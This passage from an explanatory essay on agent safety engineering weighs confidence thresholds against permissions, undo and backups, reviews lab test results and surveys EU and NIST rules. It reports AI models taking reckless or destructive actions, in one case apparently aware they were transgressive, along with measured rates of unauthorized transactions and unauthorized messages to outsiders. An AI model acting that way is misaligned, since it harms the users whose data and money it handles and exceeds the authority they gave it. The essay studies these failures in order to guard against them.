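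Permissions also lower the threshold by reducing $D$. An assistant that can delete only one event at a time can do much less damage in one step, although it could still take many steps.

### Which should come first

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme treated calibration as central to the safety of programs that act on the world. Railway took a different view after the PocketOS deletion, promising in the title of a post that guardrails would fix the problem. An engineer with limited time has to decide whether to work on calibration or guardrails first.

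Limits and undo are useful alongside confidence scores because the scores usually come from the same model that made the mistake, and a model can't give a low score to an error it can't detect. In the BigCodeBench tests, for example, two models' most confident programs all failed. A permission applies in the same way whether the model's confidence is 0.5 or 0.999.

Some destructive actions may not come from ignorance. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that an analysis of the model's internal states indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. If the model was aware, better calibration alone wouldn't have stopped those actions, because something else would have had to act on that awareness.

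The argument for using confidence estimates alongside permissions is that a permission covers a kind of action, while the user wants a particular one. In the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. The agent was allowed to issue refunds as part of its job. A limit of $500 would stop a refund of $5,000, but not a refund of $300 to a customer who was owed $30. A rule that recalculated each refund from records would catch this mistake, but such rules only work when the records determine the correct answer, and a calendar can't show which Dana the user meant.

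Limits strict enough to prevent all such errors would also make the agent useless, because an assistant that can't delete anything can't cancel a meeting. Once a company permits an action that is sometimes wrong, it needs a way to decide when the agent should ask a question or the action should be checked. A confidence score is one way to decide, but current evidence suggests it is often a poor one.

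The objection that confidence scores fail when they are most needed is strongest when a score is the only barrier before an irreversible action, and weaker when the score is used to choose which of 1,000 reversible changes a person should check. If the score ranks those changes somewhat better than chance, the person finds more mistakes for the same effort than by checking at random, and any mistakes they miss can still be reversed.

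Safeguards work better together if they fail on different errors. Suppose a confidence threshold stops 60 of 100 wrong deletions, and users reverse 95% of ordinary mistakes. If the two safeguards fail independently, two wrong deletions become permanent. But the 40 that pass the threshold are the plausible ones, and users may overlook them for the same reason the model did. If users reverse only 70% of those, 12 become permanent. Pan and colleagues similarly warn against multiplying the reliability of the parts of a multi-agent system without evidence that they fail independently.

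Nobody has published the figures that would settle the matter, which are the share of real harm that comes from forbidden actions and the share that comes from permitted but mistaken ones. Published incidents overrepresent deleted data, so they make the case for limits look stronger than it should. Pan and colleagues describe controls on what agents may do and remember as sound engineering, but say that nobody has yet quantified their effect on reliability in the field.

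Limits and tested backups still seem the better place to start for an agent that can destroy things. They protect against the losses whose probability is hardest to estimate accurately enough, and engineers can check that they work without understanding the model. They do very little for a system that only answers questions from a database, where it is better to work on confidence scores and on checks against definitions that people have approved.

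### What laboratories report

Laboratories now test for destructive actions before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model must finish a task without overwriting a user's changes to the same files. The score for avoiding overwrites was 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, and 0.73 for Luna, the smallest. When the model also had to do the task correctly, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.32. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on avoiding overwrites, at 0.88, but OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them.

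OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of harm in simulated workplaces. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is a list of instructions for when the model must get the user's approval.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
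|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy greatly helped the older model. It tells the model to ask before certain kinds of action, however likely the action is to be right, so it doesn't need a confidence score. But it works only if the model follows it, and Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of cases. A payment system that refused any purchase without a recorded approval would not depend on the model following instructions.

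An observed failure rate of 0.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it takes about 300 runs without a failure to support even the claim that the true rate is below 1%. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

Such rates also depend on the test. In the July card, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.98 for confirming financial transactions. In the harder workplace tests in September, the same model made unauthorized transactions in 7.4% of cases, even with the policy. A company can't infer the risk for its own payment system from either figure.

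Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and reports flaws in code much more often. These measurements of model behavior all leave out whether a model's confidence before a destructive action predicted whether the user wanted it, which someone setting an execution threshold would need to know. The published contents of the GPT-5.6 card include no section on calibration.

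### What official texts ask for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets separate requirements for accuracy and for human oversight. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their makers must state in the instructions how accurate the systems are and how they measured this. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an ordinary calendar assistant would usually fall outside these rules.

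Neither article requires confidence scores, calibrated or not. The maker of a hiring tool could declare 90% accuracy without telling users which answers are more likely to be wrong. Calibrated scores might help a maker meet the requirement that overseers can interpret the output correctly, but the maker could choose another method.

In the United States, the main official guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Pan and colleagues summarise its four functions as governing (who is accountable and who controls changes), mapping the context of use, measuring through tests and monitoring, and managing the risks identified. A newer NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, describes how to plan an evaluation by stating the objective, building tests for the context, applying the measurements and questioning the evidence.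 An organisation could measure calibration under either framework, but as summarised, both describe a process without prescribing a particular score.

In February 2026 NIST also launched a programme on the identity, security and interoperability of agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). NIST's web page for the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes agents that people adopt "with confidence", but "confidence" here means public trust. Identity standards could make permissions easier to enforce, because a database could identify which agent sent a request and on whose behalf.

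| Text | What it asks for or reports | Calibrated confidence? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Twelve reliability metrics | Yes, as one of them | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Six dimensions and a written case for reliability | Yes, under predictability | No |
| OpenAI's tests of destructive actions | Rates of harmful outcomes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Accuracy and human oversight | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
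| NIST's risk framework | A process for managing risk | Not specifically | No |
| NIST's agent initiative | Identity, security and interoperability | No | No |

The explicit requests for calibrated confidence come from researchers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum consistency and predictability scores before moving a customer-service agent from a trial into normal use. For agents that write code, they suggest stricter rules about destructive operations.

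### Retesting after a change

A threshold is based on past results from one combination of model, instructions, tools, data and task. Pan and colleagues treat evidence about an AI system as valid only while these conditions stay materially the same. Rabanser and colleagues add that even a minor change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour.

A company that tests only for accuracy can approve a model upgrade that makes its results worse. Suppose it sets a threshold of 0.9 for $L = 9$. Its old model gets 80 of 100 programs right and scores 60 of them at 0.9 or above, of which 57 are right. Running those 60 gains 57 − 3 × 9 = 30. The new model gets 88 programs right but is more confident about everything. It scores 98 programs at 0.9 or above, of which 87 are right, and running them gains 87 − 11 × 9 = −12.

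The data can change while the model stays the same. Let $b$ be the share of all programs that are right, and $k$ the number of times more common a given score is among right programs than among wrong ones. The probability $p$ that a program with that score is right follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = k \times \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

If 80% of programs are right and a program with a certain score is right 95% of the time, then $k$ is 19/4 = 4.75. Suppose the company then connects a messier database, on which only half the programs are right. Even if the score separates right from wrong programs as well as before, a program with the same score is now right with probability 4.75/5.75, or about 0.83. At $L = 9$, the company should stop running programs with that score.

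If only the base rate has changed, the company only needs to check a sample of new programs to estimate $b$ and shift the scores accordingly. If $k$ has changed as well, as it easily might on an unfamiliar database, the company needs to recalibrate from scratch.

A change of task or tools can also alter $L$. An agent that moves from drafting refunds to sending them may write the same programs with the same accuracy, but its mistakes now cost money. If a calendar service switched the default deletion from a single meeting to the whole series, a well-tested command would become dangerous, even though neither the model nor the request had changed.

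Rabanser and colleagues recommend automatic tests after every update, with an alert when a reliability metric changes by more than chance would explain. Testing a confidence threshold this way means rerunning a stored set of requests in a disposable copy and comparing the agent's confidence scores with the results. Until there are enough results, the company can have the agent keep recording its confidence but ask a person about every action that is hard to reverse. Evidence about the backups doesn't go out of date in the same way when only the model changes, provided the new agent can't access them.

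Monitoring has to count successes as well as mistakes. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports from companies that tested self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's had driven so much further that their rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Waymo's rate also appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but once the researchers accounted for events coming in clusters, the fall could have been due to chance. Similarly, an agent that makes five wrong deletions in the month after an update may have got worse, or may just have made more deletions overall.
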